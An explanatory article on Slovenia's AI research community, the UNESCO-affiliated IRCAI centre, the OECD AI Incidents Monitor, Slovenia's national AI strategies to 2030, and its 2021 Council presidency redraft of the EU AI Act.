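# Slovenia's AI programme, the UNESCO centre IRCAI and AI ethics diplomacy

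## Slovenia's AI researchers and the UNESCO centre in Ljubljana

Slovenia is a Central European country of about two million people and a member of the European Union. Its researchers have worked on artificial intelligence (AI) for half a century. Since 2020 its capital, Ljubljana, has hosted the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI), a body affiliated with UNESCO, the United Nations organisation for education, science and culture.

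Most of the research comes from the University of Ljubljana and the Jožef Stefan Institute (JSI), the country's main public research institute. *Research organisations*, a short history by the Slovenian Artificial Intelligence Society (SLAIS), dates the first work to 1972 at the JSI. An AI group followed there in 1979 and a university laboratory in 1981, both under Ivan Bratko. Bratko worked on machine learning, robotics and computer chess, and his textbook on the programming language Prolog went through four English editions, according to IAS's *Ivan Bratko*. Many of the early problems came from medicine. One of the first data sets, from Ljubljana's Institute of Oncology, described 339 patients.

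Nada Lavrač worked on rule induction, the automatic search for if-then rules in data, especially for medical use. She used to head the JSI's Department of Knowledge Technologies. Sašo Džeroski heads it now and is technical coordinator of the Slovenian AI Factory, a computing project (Glusic, 2026). Marko Grobelnik, of the JSI's Department for Artificial Intelligence, builds systems that analyse world news and is the Slovenian researcher most often involved in international AI policy.

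Slovenia's AI research community is small. One national research programme, COBISS's *Artificial Intelligence for Science*, lists 84 researchers from eight organisations. On 30 September 2026 the community gained a branch of ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers, called ELLIS Unit Slovenia. Lavrač directs the host of the unit's *Kick-off Event*, and the host's partners include the JSI and the universities of Ljubljana and Maribor.

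### How news reports become OECD incident records

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly high-income countries, now uses one product of the JSI's news research daily. Its online AI Policy Observatory collects data on AI and on what governments do about it. In April 2020, *International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence in full swing*, published on the Slovenian government's website, GOV.SI, credited IRCAI and the JSI's AI laboratory with developing the observatory. Parts of this broad claim are easy to trace. The observatory takes news data from Event Registry, a platform that Grobelnik and three co-authors presented in 2014. In *Pojavljanje incidentov ob uporabi Umetne Inteligence*, Grobelnik, Massri and colleagues (2024) describe another tool that they helped the OECD design and build, the AI Incidents Monitor. Slovenia's digital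 ministry and research agency supported the work.

Grobelnik also helped decide what the monitor counts, as one of four co-chairs of the expert group behind the OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). The paper defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

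The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor identifies AI incidents and hazards in the news. If forty newspapers report that a self-driving car has injured a pedestrian, Event Registry, which processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups the reports into one "event" and tags it with concepts such as "self-driving car". The monitor retrieves every event with an AI tag, about 1,000 a day. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, uses the event summaries to filter out events that seem unrelated to any harm. A larger model, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The same two models then classify each article, and the event takes the majority classification. For example, an event first classified as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are classified as hazards.

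A third model, o3-mini, uses three articles from highly ranked outlets to fill in a record with a title, a summary, the country, the type and severity of harm, and the people affected. Finally, to avoid counting the accident twice, software turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists, and selects the ten existing records closest to the new one. If o3-mini determines that one of them belongs with the accident, the two are merged. Otherwise, the accident enters the monitor as a new incident. The process runs daily on events between one and four days old.

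The OECD has worked this way since November 2024. An earlier version, which used older machine-learning techniques, had recorded 12,883 incidents and hazards from 70,612 articles by the end of August 2024. Grobelnik and colleagues give examples from it that show why such a number needs careful reading. A search for Slovenia returned two incidents. One concerned Microsoft's rising carbon emissions and involved Slovenia only because a journalist had remarked that the company used more electricity than the whole country. A search for generative AI returned a story with no obvious harm, about Apple developing an "AI personality" to replace its assistant Siri.

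The newer method should remove more of these strays, but it will still miss harms that no journalist reports, such as a faulty scoring system in a welfare office or a case that a company settles quietly. The OECD accepts that its records are probably only a subset of what happens, and it does not independently verify the stories. Reports that appear more than four days after the event may be recorded as a separate incident. The number of incidents and hazards recorded each day is also uncertain, because the OECD's description gives about 10 in one passage and 30 in another.

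The monitor is still useful. Labour researchers, for example, have used it to look for harms to workers and found 600 incidents with that tag. But a rise in its count may reflect more harm or just more news coverage. The OECD notes on the monitor's front page that incidents seem to be getting more media attention, while their share of all AI news has fallen. It plans to add open submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions, which would make the count less dependent on the press.

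### A UNESCO centre that Slovenia pays for

IRCAI is based at the same institute. It is a UNESCO Category 2 centre, which means that it carries UNESCO's name but is not part of UNESCO. The agreement between the Slovenian government and UNESCO sets out the conditions. *Zakon o ratifikaciji Sporazuma med Vlado Republike Slovenije in Organizacijo Združenih narodov* (2020), the ratification law published in the official gazette, Uradni list, reproduces the agreement in full.

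Slovenia has committed to providing "all the resources, either financial or in kind" that the centre needs to function. This covers premises, maintenance, administrative staff and money, which the centre receives through the JSI. UNESCO may lend experts, exchange staff temporarily or, in exceptional cases, second someone, but it is not obliged to do so and is not liable for what the centre does. Its main contribution is letting the centre add "under the auspices of UNESCO" to its name and use the logo. For a research group that wants to advise governments in Africa or the Caribbean, that permission is probably worth more than a modest grant.

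A governing board of up to nine members approves the work plan and staffing, and examines the annual reports and audits. The government, UNESCO's Director-General, the Slovenian National Commission for UNESCO and the JSI have one seat each, Slovenian universities have two, and other member states can have up to three. Slovenian bodies therefore hold at least five seats to UNESCO's one. UNESCO's leverage comes from its powers to evaluate the centre at any time, leave the agreement on 30 days' notice, and decline to renew it when the six-year term ends.

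In practice, the state does not pay for everything. IRCAI (2020) described the centre as "partially directly funded" by Slovenia, and The Slovenia Times' *Artificial intelligence research centre kicking into action* reported in March 2020 that the centre would have to find other financing as well. This fits the agreement if the state covers the running costs and grants cover the projects. Neither the agreement nor the government's announcements of the signing and the launch give a figure for the state's contribution.

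### From proposal to launch

The idea for an AI centre followed UNESCO's second world congress on open educational resources, or free teaching materials, which Slovenia hosted in September 2017. The education ministry adopted a proposal for the centre in May 2018, and UNESCO sent a technical mission in January 2019 to assess the plan's feasibility. UNESCO's Executive Board, on which Slovenia then had a seat, backed the plan in April. In a note to EU education ministers, the Council of the European Union's *International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence under the auspices of UNESCO* (2019), Slovenia asked for their support at the coming General Conference, the assembly of all UNESCO's members.

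The General Conference approved the centre unanimously in November 2019. GOV.SI's *Signing of the agreement to establish an International AI Research Centre* dates the decision to 26 November, while an agency report from Paris gives 25 November. Slovenia and UNESCO signed the agreement on 5 March 2020, and Parliament ratified it on 9 July by 81 votes to 0, according to The Slovenia's *UNESCO opens Artificial Intelligence center in Ljubljana*. UNESCO's notification of 1 October 2020 brought it into force. The centre's public launch took place on 29 and 30 March 2021, online because of the pandemic. It drew more than 1,000 registrations from over 50 countries, according to GOV.SI's *The launch event of IRCAI* (2021).

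In April 2020, a month after the signing, the government announced that the centre was "fully operational". This was legally wrong, because parliament had not yet voted and the agreement was more than five months from taking effect. The claim was closer to the truth about staffing, because Slovenia had told the EU ministers that it would create IRCAI by converting an existing JSI unit, the Centre for Knowledge Transfer in Information Technologies. The head of that unit, Mitja Jermol, is now IRCAI's deputy head. The achievements the government listed in April 2020 were the OECD observatory and a coronavirus tracker that had taken a week to develop. The JSI was already doing this kind of work, and the agreement added a name and a mandate.

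At the launch, UNESCO's Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, said that none of the organisation's other centres dealt with AI. That changed in 2023, when UNESCO's General Conference gave a centre for AI research and ethics in Riyadh the same status as IRCAI, according to Saudi Gazette's *Riyadh's ICAIRE granted UNESCO Category 2 status*.

### What the centre has done

IRCAI's first substantial work for UNESCO also came before the agreement was in force. From 27 to 29 July 2020, it ran an online consultation with 74 experts from 25 countries on the draft of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. UNESCO then asked IRCAI to analyse the results of all the regional consultations. This work is among the best documented in the centre's record because UNESCO confirmed it when Azoulay publicly thanked the team for leading the regional consultation.

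Its most visible product since then is the Global Top 100, a list of AI projects that serve the Sustainable Development Goals, which UN members set for 2030 and which cover poverty, health, climate and other matters. IRCAI's *News* mentions a scientific and ethical review of the projects. The centre rates some of them "outstanding", including ten in the first edition. They have included open-source forecasts of solar power, a tool for monitoring wildlife in places without a reliable internet connection, and a system in the Mexican state of Jalisco that helps detect eye disease in people with diabetes. Some come from well-known organisations, such as NASA Harvest and the International Finance Corporation.

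The list is useful as a directory, but it is weak evidence that IRCAI has changed anything, because a project has to exist before the centre can list it. Better evidence would be that a project gained money, users or a government contract because it was listed.

NAIXUS, the centre's network of research institutes working on AI and sustainable development, more directly addresses the agreement's call for special emphasis on Africa. Its African members met in Accra in September 2023, alongside the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning conference, to review progress and plan further work. The meeting was an early step, and the network's success depends on the joint research that follows.

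The Compute for Climate Fellowship involves more money. IRCAI and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, choose climate start-ups and fund a proof of concept for each. They announced eight start-ups in November 2024 and 23 in July 2025, and the fourth edition, for 2026, offers up to $2 million in AWS credits. Credits buy time on Amazon's servers, so they cost Amazon less than their face value and may win it customers. AWS probably benefits from the partnership, since it has come back for a fourth round.

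The centre also helped to organise the first International AI Olympiad, for 90 young participants, in September 2024, and hosted another in Ljubljana in February 2026. It started an academic journal on AI for sustainable development, and its experts worked on a profile of Georgia's digital economy for the International Telecommunication Union, another UN agency. IRCAI's *Research* lists 18 projects, many of them with EU money. The centre announced €9 million in EU funding for one of them, RAIDO, on trustworthy and energy-saving AI. EU research grants of that size normally go to a consortium, so the figure does not show how much IRCAI itself receives.

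In 2026 the centre presented an international research agenda for "ethical by design" AI as its response to the global debate over AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Technology executives were prominent in that debate at the time. "Ethical by design" usually means that ethical requirements shape a system from the first specification, whereas much safety work consists of testing and restraining a model that already exists. The two approaches are compatible but need different skills, and the first is closer to what UNESCO and IRCAI have done so far. The agenda is only a plan, so its value depends on who takes up the research. The JSI is also involved in AI safety through Grobelnik. The institute credited him with a "pivotal role" at the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, held at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris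 (Jožef Stefan Institute, 2026).

### Still inside the institute

In March 2020 Jermol told the press that the JSI would host IRCAI at first and that the centre would operate independently in about two years. The Slovenia Times expected it to become a legal person soon.

By the end of 2026 IRCAI had not moved out of the Jožef Stefan Institute (JSI). JSI's *International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence under the auspices of UNESCO* presents IRCAI as one of the institute's own centres, and the two share a street address. When IRCAI announced the RAIDO grant, after the two years were up, it described itself as operating within JSI's AI department. IRCAI's *Team* lists 23 people, one of them on leave, and 22 have JSI e-mail addresses. Some, including Grobelnik, also work in the AI department, so the list overstates how many people the centre has to itself.

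The national research register gives a smaller number. In August 2026 COBISS's *Mednarodni raziskovalni center za umetno inteligenco* listed a group of five, two of them with the status of junior expert or technical associate. It linked the group to 64 publications in Scopus, with 2,797 citations. The Artificial Intelligence for Science programme, with 84 researchers, had 2,781 publications and 118,842 citations. Many of IRCAI's citations probably belong to its head, John Shawe-Taylor, a mathematician who was prominent in machine learning long before the centre existed. IRCAI is therefore a small part of Slovenian AI research. It mostly brings people together, trains them and gives advice.

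It is less clear whether the failure to separate has done any damage. The JSI has almost a thousand researchers, a payroll and long experience of EU grants, and a new body of 20 people would have had to build or buy all of that. But the arrangement makes IRCAI less accountable. Because it shares staff with the institute and gets its money through it, an outsider cannot easily tell what Slovenia spends on IRCAI or which results the UNESCO status made possible.

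UNESCO has evidently been satisfied with the centre. The agreement's six-year term ended on 1 October 2026, and at the centre's anniversary that May the JSI's director, Leon Cizelj, described an extension of the UNESCO status for another eight years, according to IRCAI (2026). Under the agreement, renewal requires an assessment by the Director-General and comments from the Executive Board. If both sides followed that procedure, someone outside Slovenia has reviewed the centre's record and found it good enough, though the anniversary report cites none of the findings. UNESCO assesses whether a centre contributes to UNESCO's own programme, and the host country or the centre pays for the evaluation. A centre that runs consultations well and sends good speakers could pass without anyone checking what became of the start-ups and projects it promoted.

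The other outside evidence is similar. UNESCO, Amazon and the International Telecommunication Union chose to work with IRCAI, which shows demand for what it offers, but not that a ministry changed a policy or a climate start-up survived because of the centre. At the anniversary, Jermol said the next phase would aim at "measurable impact". The fellowship would be a sensible place to start measuring, since its earliest start-ups have now had time to succeed or fail.

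## The national AI programme to 2025 and its successor

Slovenia's first national AI strategy, the government's *National Programme to Promote the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), took shape in the same year as IRCAI. Seventeen ministries and government bodies helped to draft it, with outside experts who included Ivan Bratko, Sašo Džeroski and Marko Grobelnik. An inter-ministerial working group approved the text on 18 December 2020, and the government adopted it on 27 May 2021. The programme covered 2020 to 2025, so almost 17 months of it had passed before the government's decision committed the ministries to it.

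### Ten objectives and €110 million

The National Programme has ten strategic objectives, divided into 69 numbered measures. Each measure has at least one indicator with a value for 2020 and a target for 2025, and the programme has 86 indicators in all. The drafters also sorted the work into six areas of action: research and development, deployment, infrastructure, preparing society for change, international cooperation, and standardisation.

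A steering committee of state secretaries, the officials directly below ministers, was to guide the work. The ministry in charge of the information society chaired the committee and was to report results to the government each year. This was the Ministry of Public Administration until early 2023, when the government set up a Ministry of Digital Transformation.

The government planned to spend about €110 million of public money, divided as follows.

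| Objective | Planned spending (€ million) |
|---|---|
| Model uses of AI in business, the public sector and society | 47.95 |
| AI research and innovation | 40.10 |
| Technical infrastructure | 11.58 |
| Education and skills | 4.10 |
| International cooperation | 1.80 |
| Security | 1.50 |
| Public confidence in AI | 1.50 |
| Legal and ethical framework | 0.70 |
| Links between researchers, companies and users | 0.40 |
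| National AI observatory | 0.37 |

Research and model uses account for four-fifths of the total. The legal framework and the observatory, which was to monitor the whole effort, together receive about 1%.

The €110 million came to about €52.5 a head over five years, or €10.5 a year. The government compared this with a European Commission estimate that Slovenia had invested €3.4 a head in AI in 2018, the fourth-lowest figure in the EU, where Denmark led with €42.7. The 2018 estimate left out Slovenian data on research spending and some salaries, so the starting point was probably higher and the planned tripling less impressive than it looks. The estimate also counted private investment, whereas the €110 million was public money only. The new level would have put Slovenia 15th in the EU only if investment in other countries had stayed the same, which the government did not expect.

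The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* gives a later figure. By November 2024, Slovenian officials estimated that AI investment from 2021 to 2026 would reach €112.7 million, including €65.3 million from the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's pandemic recovery fund. This total is close to the amount planned for the programme, but it is a forecast that covers an extra year and does not show how much the state actually spent.

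Deciding what counts as AI spending is also hard. The OECD lists a €2.95 million scheme to retrain women for jobs in information technology, but only about €22,000 of that went on AI, enough to train 89 people. Counting the whole scheme as AI investment would overstate the figure more than a hundredfold.

### Five promises and what became of them

One measure committed Slovenia to supporting a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The government argued that machines cannot make human-like decisions about the principles governing attacks in war, such as telling civilians from combatants and keeping harm proportionate. It said that only humans can be accountable for decisions about life and death. The target was one government position by 2025. The measure relied on the ministries' ordinary work, for which the programme budgeted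 nothing.

The successor strategy, the Government of Slovenia's *NSAI 2030*, reviews the old programme's results but does not list a position on autonomous weapons among them. The new objective on security and defence keeps the demand for human oversight but drops the call for a ban on these weapons.

The review also does not mention a national "AI ambassador", who was to be the public's single point of information, or a yearly conference about AI law and ethics. The targets were five conferences and two ambassadors, although the role was meant to be a single point of information. The review is the government's own account, but it covers the main developments and does not go through the indicators one by one, so it does not show whether any ambassador was appointed or any conference held.

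The outcome is clearer for the National Programme's planned mechanism for checking that AI systems comply with the law. In October 2025 parliament passed an act naming the authorities that enforce the EU's AI Act in Slovenia, so the mechanism exists, at least in law. Slovenia would have needed it even without the programme, because the AI Act required every member state to create one.

The observatory did not become the permanent institution promised in the programme. The Government of Slovenia blames inadequate assessment structures and poorly connected data, and NSAI 2030 includes a plan for an observatory at the Ministry of Digital Transformation.

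These last two cases also show what was wrong with the indicators. The target for the oversight mechanism was one commissioned research project. The observatory had three measures, including the development of its website, and the target for each was also one research project. A ministry could therefore have reported complete success after four research projects, without setting up the oversight mechanism or the observatory. Even more oddly, the indicator for better dialogue with the media was a list of the people responsible for AI at the ministries.

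Some of the baselines were doubtful too. The programme sets the 2020 baseline for Slovenia's involvement in OECD working groups at zero, but elsewhere it promises to help Slovenians "maintain their active participation" in the OECD.

Counting activities can only show what officials did. To learn whether oversight works, for instance, the government would need to know how many unlawful systems the authorities found and whether the people affected obtained a remedy. Activities are still useful to count because they are easy to check and within a ministry's control. A ministry can decide to hold a conference, but public trust in AI depends on many things it does not control.

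### The government's own verdict

In NSAI 2030, the Government of Slovenia found that the programme had lacked central coordination and a common system for monitoring progress. Ministries had worked largely on their own, which led to fragmented projects and slow progress, and it was "not possible to clearly assess the effects". The original programme had included a steering committee and yearly reports to address the risk that overlapping measures could radically reduce its impact, but these were evidently not enough.

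Cedars, a consultancy that studied the results for the Ministry of Cohesion and Regional Development, found that Slovenia had missed some of its targets. NSAI 2030 does not state how many. Cedars also counted 11 AI solutions in the Slovenian public sector, compared with a European average of 27.

The share of companies using AI rose from 11.4% in 2023 to 20.9% in 2024, well above the EU average of 13.5%, though a separate national plan had aimed for 33%. It is hard to credit the National Programme with much of this rise, because generative AI tools were spreading across Europe in the same period.

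Some public projects produced working systems. According to the OECD, the environment agency uses neural networks to forecast sea levels and coastal floods, and the tax office uses predictive models to identify suspicious VAT returns. The tax office has also introduced a pilot AI assistant for handling documents. These systems came from separate agencies, which fits the government's complaint that nobody was directing the work as a whole.

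### Sovereignty and the Slovenian language

The government prepared NSAI 2030 during 2025, with two surveys, a consultation in September and a month of public discussion starting on 17 November. It scheduled adoption for 22 January 2026.

The new strategy has five objectives instead of ten: sovereign and trustworthy AI, wider use of AI, Slovenian knowledge and innovation, security and defence, and a stronger international position. Six "building blocks" support them: computing infrastructure, data, software, skills, ethics and regulation, and help for companies and other users.

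The main addition is sovereignty, which the Government of Slovenia defines as the state's ability to keep "control, choice and influence" over critical parts of AI, not necessarily to own them. The central project is a national AI platform, a single gateway through which companies, public bodies and researchers can use advanced models. The platform will offer both commercial and open models and will run on machines elsewhere in the EU until Slovenia has its own infrastructure for it, so in practice sovereignty means being able to change suppliers more than doing without foreign ones.

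The strategy is much less restrained about language. In it, the government warns that if Slovenian does not secure a place in AI, the language will begin to disappear, "and with it, the Slovenian nation and state". The strategy offers little evidence for this extreme prediction. A more modest argument is more convincing. Slovenian has few speakers, so foreign companies have little commercial reason to make their models good at Slovenian law, dialects or administrative language. If officials and doctors come to rely on these companies' models, mistakes in Slovenian will carry over into public services.

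The government's remedy is to gather Slovenian text and speech in a shared "language data space" for training models. It also promises to include copyrighted works only with their owners' express consent. That protects writers and publishers in a small market, but it further limits the supply of good Slovenian data, which the strategy already lists as an obstacle. The strategy proposes voluntary licences, possibly with payment, to ease the shortage. Their effect will depend largely on how many owners accept them.

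NSAI 2030 also has a short passage on highly autonomous AI, or artificial general intelligence. The Government of Slovenia notes that experts disagree about when such systems will arrive, if ever, but considers them a particular risk to security and defence. It calls for national expertise, guidelines and governance mechanisms to detect and manage the risks early. In an appendix, it warns that such AI could threaten humanity's survival if it is not aligned with human values. The passage is notable because the strategy is mostly about adoption and infrastructure, but it names no institution, deadline or budget for managing the risks.

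### Supercomputers and language models

The strategy's most tangible part is computing. Vega, a supercomputer at the Institute of Information Science (IZUM) in Maribor, began operating in 2021 and was then among the 50 most powerful in the EU. The Government of Slovenia lists it among the developments during the National Programme, but the EU's 2014–2020 cohesion funds paid for it, so the programme deserves little of the credit.

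In March 2025 IZUM, the JSI and their partners won European funding for a more powerful successor machine and for the Slovenian AI Factory, a centre that will give researchers, companies and public bodies computing time, data and advice. The OECD puts the cost at €150 million, more than the National Programme's entire budget. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, pays half, the Slovenian budget 40% (about €60 million) and the EU's regional development fund 10%.

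Arnes, the public body that runs Slovenia's academic network, is building a data centre in Maribor for the new supercomputer. Work began in 2025. A nearby hydroelectric plant is to supply the electricity, and the city hopes to use the waste heat to warm a neighbourhood. Neither the building nor the computer was ready when the government finished NSAI 2030 in January 2026.

The AI Factory is mainly for research and for training models. For everyday use, the government plans a separate "inference infrastructure" of computers that run finished models to answer users' requests. This may matter more to small companies and municipalities, which are unlikely to train a large model but may want to use one without sending their data abroad.

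PoVeJMo, a research programme led by the University of Ljubljana's computer science faculty, is developing GaMS, Slovenia's own language model, trained on Slovenian texts. The programme runs from 2023 to 2026, and a follow-up project applies large language models to the humanities. The OECD does not give a separate cost for PoVeJMo. Slovenia also belongs to a European consortium for language technology, to which it contributes €27,000 a year in cash and supercomputer time worth €416,000.

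It is not yet clear whether GaMS is worth the public money, which depends on whether it handles Slovenian tasks better, more cheaply or more safely than the commercial models that the national platform will also offer. NSAI 2030 provides for a national reference function to assess the quality of language models, and that function could make this comparison.

Other support has been slower to arrive. The OECD describes a planned AI Competence Centre, with €2 million a year, as a one-stop shop for smaller companies. It dates the public call for a consortium to run the centre to December 2024, while the Government of Slovenia dates a call to June 2025. By the time of NSAI 2030, the National Programme had reached its end date and the centre was still "being established".

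### New management and a new government

NSAI 2030 gives the Ministry of Digital Transformation the central role that no ministry filled effectively under the old programme. The ministry hosts the planned observatory and chairs a permanent coordination group, which reports every year. A separate AI Council, with members from research, business, trade unions, civil society, culture and the media, is to advise the government at least three times a year. Regular action plans will set out the measures, responsible bodies, deadlines and funding. The government promises a full review in 2028.

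Parts of this resemble the arrangement that failed, which also had a coordinating committee, yearly reports and a planned observatory. The more promising changes are a ministry focused mainly on digital policy and a commitment to measure effects such as productivity, the quality of public services and trust in AI as recorded by opinion polls. But many of the new indicators still count things like events and delegations, and many have no target value yet.

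Another weakness is that the observatory, though meant to be independent of the other ministries, will sit inside the one that runs the strategy. If the results are poor, that ministry will have an interest in how the observatory presents them.

NSAI 2030 also has no overall budget. The Government of Slovenia left funding amounts to be set in the action plans, the first of which was due within nine months of adoption. On the January timetable, that meant by October 2026.

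By then Slovenia had a new government under Janez Janša, who had been prime minister when the National Programme was adopted. The government set up a Strategic Council for Artificial Intelligence and Digitalisation to advise him, as the news site siol.net reported in *48 oseb bo Janezu Janši svetovalo pri razvoju umetne inteligence*. Mark Boris Andrijanič, Slovenia's first minister for digital transformation, chairs the council and led a similar one under Janša's previous government.

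The 48 members first met on 20 November 2026, according to Primorske novice's *Janša* (2026). They will work in six groups, on digital government, digital health, schools, cybersecurity, AI in the economy, and the business environment. The groups were to start in early December and produce a first package of measures by early March 2027. Members will then help the ministries carry out the measures, which gives them more influence than advisers usually have. One of the main ideas is a mobile app that lets citizens deal with the state in a few clicks. Janša's wider goal is for Slovenia to be among the five most digitally developed countries by about 2031.

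The council is also to prepare the expert groundwork for new laws and regulations, and for additions to the previous government's digital transformation strategy, which Janša said recent changes in AI had left badly out of date. Primorske novice does not mention NSAI 2030 by name, but NSAI 2030 builds on the wider digital strategy, Digital Slovenia 2030, and would probably be affected by changes to it. It is also unclear how the new council relates to the AI Council in NSAI 2030, which was to have permanent seats for trade unions, culture and the media.

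NSAI 2030 leaves measures and funding to the action plans, so the new government can change the programme's direction without rewriting the document. None of the council's six groups is devoted to the Slovenian language, ethics or research computing. Janša also asked for solutions that others have already tested, because he wants to put them into practice quickly. This could bring visible improvements sooner than a national platform would, but it may also favour foreign products over Slovenian ones. The new supercomputer is probably the inherited project least at risk, because European funds cover 60% of its cost.

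## The 2021 EU Council presidency and the first redraft of the AI Act

Slovenia held the presidency of the Council of the European Union from July to December 2021, just after its government had adopted the National Programme. The Council brings together ministers from the member states, and most EU laws need its approval as well as the European Parliament's. The presidency rotates among the states every six months. The presiding country's officials chair most meetings, set the agenda and redraft proposed laws until enough governments can accept them.

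The Council presidency drafts the text, which gives a small state more influence than usual, because other governments have to respond to its wording and find allies if they want to change it. The presidency cannot impose that wording. The Council normally needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 states, with 65% of the EU's population, and Slovenia has about 0.5% of it. By convention, the country in the chair also acts as a neutral broker.

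The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had published its draft of the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft sorted AI by risk. It banned a few uses, let companies sell "high-risk" systems only if they met a long list of requirements, and required little more than disclosure for systems such as chatbots. It imposed no requirements on most other AI. Portugal, which held the presidency before Slovenia, began the discussions, and Slovenia produced the first redraft.

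### Five months of meetings, seven articles

Most of the work took place in the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society, a Council group of national officials. According to Slovenia's progress report, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2021), the group met eight times on the AI Act between 6 July and 16 November, and the Commission went through the whole proposal with its members. Slovenia also ran five online workshops for experts from national capitals and another, on 30 September, on policing and justice. On 15 October, telecoms ministers discussed the AI Act by video for half a day. They supported a single law for all sectors but asked for clearer definitions, requirements companies could meet in practice, and less paperwork for small firms.

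On 5 October (12 October according to the redraft), the presidency asked the member states for written comments on the first 29 of the proposal's 85 articles, and 18 states replied. The progress report followed on 22 November. The Council of the European Union circulated the redraft, or "compromise text", on 29 November. The working party was to go through it on 30 November, and ministers discussed the state of the work on 3 December.

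The redraft covered only Articles 1 to 7 and the first three annexes, because the presidency ran out of time for Articles 8 to 22, which contain most of the requirements for high-risk systems. But the first seven articles define what counts as AI, which uses are illegal and which are high-risk, so they largely determine the scope of the rest of the law.

### What counts as AI, and what the law leaves out

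The Commission had defined an AI system as software that uses any technique on a list and generates outputs such as predictions or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The list included statistical methods, so ordinary programs could qualify. To exclude traditional software, the presidency added that a system must infer how to achieve its objectives by "learning, reasoning or modelling". This probably would not have worked, because a program that fits a trend line to last year's sales also infers something by modelling. Kazim, Güçlütürk and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Proposed EU AI Act—Presidency compromise text* that the definition could still cover almost everything.

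The Commission had exempted AI "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". The presidency extended the exemption to national security, which the EU treaty makes the sole responsibility of each member state. In *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, a commentary for the Brussels Privacy Hub, Malgieri and Tiani (2021) objected that a face-recognition system built only for national security would escape even the law's bans. Kazim and colleagues feared that governments would define national security as they liked and use the exemption for mass surveillance. They also noted that other EU laws exempt national security, though usually in narrower terms. The treaty was a good reason for some exemption but did not oblige the presidency to leave the term undefined.

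In an explanatory passage, the presidency argued that international law was better suited to regulating AI in weapons. This was consistent with the National Programme, in which Slovenia had promised to support a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

The presidency's other new exemption was for research, which the Commission's articles had not exempted. It covered systems made solely for scientific research, and all other research and development until a product reaches the market. Kazim and colleagues welcomed this but warned that companies could pass off product development as research. Malgieri and Tiani pointed out that experiments, such as those with emotion recognition, can harm people too. They preferred to let researchers suspend some rules inside supervised test environments, known as sandboxes.

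### Stricter on companies, easier on the police

The Commission had proposed to ban social scoring "by public authorities or on their behalf". Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or personality in a way that leads to unfair treatment, such as being penalised in an unrelated part of life. The presidency deleted the reference to public authorities, so the ban would also apply to private companies. A rental platform that turned tenants away because of their behaviour on social media could violate the ban.

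The presidency also strengthened the bans on manipulation. The Commission's draft protected people from AI systems that exploit them because of their age or disability, and the presidency added their social or economic situation. It made clear that a harmful effect was enough for the ban to apply, even if the company had not intended it. Malgieri and Tiani saw these changes as a response to complaints that the Commission had been too soft on companies.

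On policing, by contrast, the presidency loosened the proposed rules. The Commission had proposed to ban police from using live face recognition and similar "real-time" biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions: searching for victims of crime, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in serious cases. The presidency removed the word "imminent" from the second exception and widened it to cover threats to health and critical infrastructure. It extended the third to cover finding convicts, and stated that other bodies could use the technology on behalf of the police.

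Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, highlighted these changes on the day the text circulated. It also pointed out the removal of crime analytics from the high-risk list. Crime analytics means searching large and often unrelated data sets for hidden patterns about people. Malgieri and Tiani warned that without the high-risk safeguards, false correlations could lead to unnecessary arrests. The presidency gave no reason for the removal in its summary of the changes.

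One of the policing changes made the rules stricter. In urgent cases, the Commission would have let police start using the technology and ask for authorisation during or after the operation. The presidency required them to ask without undue delay while the system was running, and to stop at once if authorisation was refused. In the progress report, which Statewatch quoted, the presidency said only that it had "extended" the authorisation process, which readers could easily mistake for a relaxation.

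The presidency also expanded the high-risk list. It added AI that sets insurance premiums, underwrites policies or assesses claims, because a badly designed system could shut people out of insurance or discriminate against them. It also added digital infrastructure and pollution control, and required the Commission to assess every 24 months whether the list needed changing.

### Article 52a and general-purpose AI

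The most consequential change was a new article, 52a, on general-purpose AI, which the Commission's draft had not mentioned. The presidency proposed that selling or using a general-purpose system should not "by themselves only" bring it under the law. Anyone who gave the system a specific purpose covered by the law, or built it into a product with such a purpose, would become the legally responsible "provider".

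Suppose a software company sells a general image-recognition model and a manufacturer builds it into a skin-cancer scanner, which counts as high-risk. Under Article 52a, the manufacturer would have had to manage the risks, check the quality of the training data, write the technical documentation, arrange for human oversight, pass an assessment before selling the scanner and report serious incidents. The software company would have had no binding duties. The presidency wrote in an explanatory passage that suppliers should cooperate "as appropriate", but without a contract the manufacturer could not have insisted on it, even to see the training data it had to vouch for.

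The presidency reasoned that a supplier of general-purpose AI (GPAI) may have little or no influence over whether someone else's finished product complies. Kazim and colleagues found this partly convincing, since it is hard to assess a system's risk without knowing its use. But they also observed that many AI systems derive from a few general-purpose ones, which may therefore be the right place to regulate. Malgieri and Tiani accepted that the exemption would reduce burdens on developers but feared it would leave gaps in protection and fewer duties at the design stage. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reported the change without arguing for or against it.

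The critics had the better case. A manufacturer can test its scanner on patients, but only the supplier can say what went into the model, and a flaw in the model can spread to every product that uses it.

In the Act as adopted, the manufacturer still has all the high-risk duties. But under Article 25, the software company must agree in writing to give the manufacturer the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. If the model counts as a "general-purpose AI model", Article 53 also requires the software company to document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The makers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce "systemic" risks.

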